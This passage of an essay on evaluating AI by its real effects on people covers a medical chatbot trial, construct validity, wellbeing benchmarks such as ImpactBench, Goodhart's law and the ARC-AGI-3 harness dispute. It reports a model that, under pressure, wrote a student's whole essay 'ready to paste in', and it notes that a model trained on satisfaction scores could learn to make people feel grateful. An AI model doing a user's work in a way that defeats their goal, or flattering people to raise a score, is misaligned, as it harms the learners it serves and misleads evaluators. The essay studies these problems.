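The school's chatbot helped with the task but harmed the goal, whereas the chatbots in a medical trial at Oxford did not help people with the task at all, even though they did well by themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

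When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always recognise a model's right suggestion.

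The participants were acting out a problem someone else had written. A person in real pain might describe the symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as the results a patient would get from a chatbot today. The gap is the useful finding, because testing the model alone did not reveal it.

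Testing a model on simulated patients doesn't necessarily show how well it will work for real people, either. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports a system that follows clinical flowcharts with 99.1 per cent accuracy in 37,200 tests on simulated conversations. The system may turn out to be very good, but nobody can tell from its accuracy whether a worried parent would reach the right decision with it.

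### From a value to a checked measure

Any evaluator who starts from a value needs proxies for it, as an exam score is a proxy for learning. A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy.

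Suppose developers want a chatbot to treat everyone with equal respect. Part of this is that it shouldn't demean people for belonging to a social group, which is the main example in the paper. The developers get from the idea to a number in four steps:

1. They start with the *background concept*, which includes everything people mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. They narrow it to a *systematised concept*. They might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They decide to count each pattern and add up the counts.
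3. They develop *instruments*, for example written guidelines and trained people who mark each pattern in a text.
4. They apply the instruments to a sample of the chatbot's answers and obtain *measurements*.

They then check the definition and the instruments. They ask whether the measure looks reasonable (face validity) and covers the important parts of the concept (content validity). Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits the common pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". The counts should agree with other good measures of demeaning text (convergent validity) but differ from measures of mere rudeness (discriminant validity). The counts should also fit what researchers already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common cause of complaints (hypothesis validity), and help predict related facts (predictive validity).

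The last check, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measure. If a company blocks every answer with a high count, it may also block useful advice to a disabled user who asked how to deal with an insult.

People without technical training can contribute most at the second step. They can argue about which groups and patterns to include much more easily than they can examine a scoring program. If developers go straight from the word "respect" to a program, they make those choices without showing them to anyone.

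Wallach and colleagues also warn that a measure that is valid in one setting may be invalid in another. For example, when a student practices mathematics alone, a high score is decent evidence that she understands the topic. When a chatbot helps her, the score reflects what the two can do together, even if the problems and the marking are the same.

Even a perfect count of demeaning phrases would measure only the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers would have to study people to find out whether the chatbot makes them feel less respected or changes how they treat one another.

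### What wellbeing benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks are presented as measures of AI's contribution to human flourishing or wellbeing. They cover things that ordinary capability tests don't, such as whether a model encourages dependence. But like those tests, most of them measure only what a model writes.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer, and many come from existing exams. The health questions include some on anatomy and nutrition, and some of the relationship questions come from a practice exam for family therapists. AI models acting as experts grade the answers to the open questions. The researchers also had a model turn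 a questionnaire about people's own happiness into questions for chatbots.

The results suggest that the parts of the benchmark may not measure the same thing. On character, the 28 models averaged 32 out of 100 on questions with fixed answers and 87 on open ones. GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the judges, scored 6 and 85. No model reached the researchers' pass mark of 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.

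Another study shows how much such a score depends on who sets the standard. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) scored the same 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions, first by a pluralistic standard and then by a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian standard, and 31 points lower for faith and spirituality. The researchers state that their scores show agreement with one worldview, not correctness. A "flourishing" score that doesn't name its worldview would depend just as much on somebody's idea of a good life.

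The most ambitious of these projects, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and tested ten recent models in 48,540 six-turn conversations. Another AI played a teenage or adult user, and an AI judge then decided whether the model had shown a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. Models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7 per cent of tests but avoided the harmful one in only 53.1 per cent.

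The researchers checked their measures more carefully than most. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7 per cent had no definition of what they measured and only 16 per cent included tests of their statistical properties. For ImpactBench, 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and the majority agreed with the AI judge in 83.3 per cent of cases. But on four measures that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44 to 73 per cent of the time. The way these measures are defined may therefore explain part of the disagreement with the AI judge.

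Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviour they measure, so the value of each measure depends on separate evidence that the behaviour affects people. The Turkish trial provides fairly good evidence for one such behaviour, doing students' work for them. In one ImpactBench conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a simulated student for ideas, then under pressure wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". Across the measures about taking over a user's thinking, models avoided the harmful behaviour in just 22.9 per cent of tests. The behaviour that seems to have hurt students in 2023 is evidently still common in 2026. It is much less clear how far some of the other behaviours measured, such as using pet names, harm adults.

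*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in social conversations, covers at most five turns. Its developers note that this is too short to capture attachment or dependence that grows over time.

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a chatbot as an intervention, much like a medicine, and measuring its effects on people with established psychological scales, such as those for loneliness, life satisfaction and dependence. The trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks, which is long compared with a six-turn conversation but short compared with a friendship or a school career. Participants may also drop out, or behave differently because they know researchers are watching.

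One of these trials also shows why random assignment matters. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because they chose how much to use it, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

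### Are outcome trials too slow?

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in 2023, posted the paper in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. By then, developers had replaced GPT-4 several times. A critic may ask why anyone should wait for results if they always describe a model that few people still use.

A trial's results can stay useful after the model it used is outdated, if the trial tests a choice that developers still face. Bastani and colleagues compared two chatbots built on one model, and developers still have to decide whether a tutor gives hints or answers. Some trials can also be quick, like the field experiment on X, which needed ten days per person. Online companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and each time a company changes the model behind its AI tutor, it could include a short test that students take without the tutor. *Position*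 (2026), a call for language models that serve people's wellbeing, suggests asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks later.

None of this makes an effect that takes ten years to appear show up sooner. The council's best protection against such effects is the ability to stop using the product. Some developers also choose to release models faster than anyone can study them, so the lack of evidence does not show that their products are beneficial.

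### What happens when a measure becomes a target?

A more serious objection is that outcome measures fail in the same way as technical ones. A measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Social media companies found that clicks could rise without any increase in friendship, and a company could exploit a wellbeing score just as easily.

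Suppose a team has ten weeks to improve a tutor. Each week spent on better explanations raises students' understanding and their test score by 1 point each. Each week spent on coaching for the particular test raises the score by 3 points but doesn't improve understanding. While nobody rewards the team for the score, it works on explanations, and the score rises by 10 points, which accurately measures the gain in understanding. Once the team's pay depends on the score, it spends all ten weeks on coaching, and the score rises by 30 points with no gain in understanding.

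Starting from values doesn't remove this incentive, but it gives evaluators a reason to look for the problem. They can keep some test questions secret, change them regularly and use several measures that are hard to exploit all at once. They can also interview people without a fixed questionnaire. In the example, a new test on the same topic would reveal that students had learned nothing.

Evaluators should be especially careful about using wellbeing measures to train a model. *Position* proposes that follow-up surveys could become training signals once researchers have validated them. But researchers would have validated them on models that hadn't yet been trained to score well. A model that learns to raise people's reported satisfaction might do so by giving better advice or by making people feel grateful. Developers who train on one measure therefore need another that they never use for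 training.

### Why capability tests are still necessary

An outcome trial is a poor way to discover a rare disaster. If 1,000 people use a product and none is seriously injured, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true injury rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Among a million users, that could still mean about 3,000 injuries. Evaluators also have to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon, before its release, because an outcome trial would reveal them only after people had been harmed.

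Capability tests also show what has become feasible. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules a player must work out. People could solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with adapted software, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported.

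This is a large gain in the ability to make sense of something new. Anyone who wrote "AI can't learn unfamiliar rules" into a specification in March had to reconsider it within months. A council that has lowered a requirement because of a technical limit should watch such scores to judge when to try the original requirement again.

The source of the score is harder to identify. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the software around a model, its "harness", determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers. In July, The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had tripled the model's score by enabling two settings.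 OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests a model together with its software. ARC Prize replied that a common harness makes comparisons between models fair.

Both are right, because they are answering different questions. To compare models, evaluators need the same harness for all of them. To test for danger, they should use the best harness available, because an attacker would. To find out whether a product helps people, they should test the version people will get. In the Turkish school, the same model harmed students' exam results under one set of instructions and left them roughly unchanged under another.

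An ARC-AGI-3 score, even 100 per cent, doesn't show that anyone is better off. The benchmark's games don't involve patients or students, and its designers didn't set out to measure benefit. It would be a mistake to treat the rise from under 1 per cent to 100 as a forecast of how much people's lives will improve.

### Which test answers which question?

Evaluators can run these tests in order, from cheap and quick to slow and expensive. A product that fails an early test may not need the later ones, but a product that passes still does.

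| Question | Test | For the fall alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task? | Capability test | How many staged falls does it detect in a laboratory? |
| Could it do serious damage? | Danger test, with the best tools an attacker might have | Could a burglar use it to learn when a resident is out? |
| Does it behave as the specification requires? | Behaviour test, with real or simulated users | Does any image leave the device? |
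| Can people use it successfully? | Trial with the intended users | Do residents keep it on and know how to call for help? |
| Are people better off than with the best alternative? | Randomised outcome trial | Do fewer people wait for hours than with handrails, or with nothing new? |
| Does the benefit last, and who pays for it? | Long follow-up and open interviews | Do neighbours still answer after two years, and do friends still visit? |

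An evaluator needs to go further down the table when more is at stake. For a sleep tracker that people can easily stop using, the first four rows may be enough. A city that plans to put an AI tutor in every classroom needs all six, and it should run the outcome trial while some classrooms still don't have the tutor, because afterwards there will be no classrooms left to compare against.
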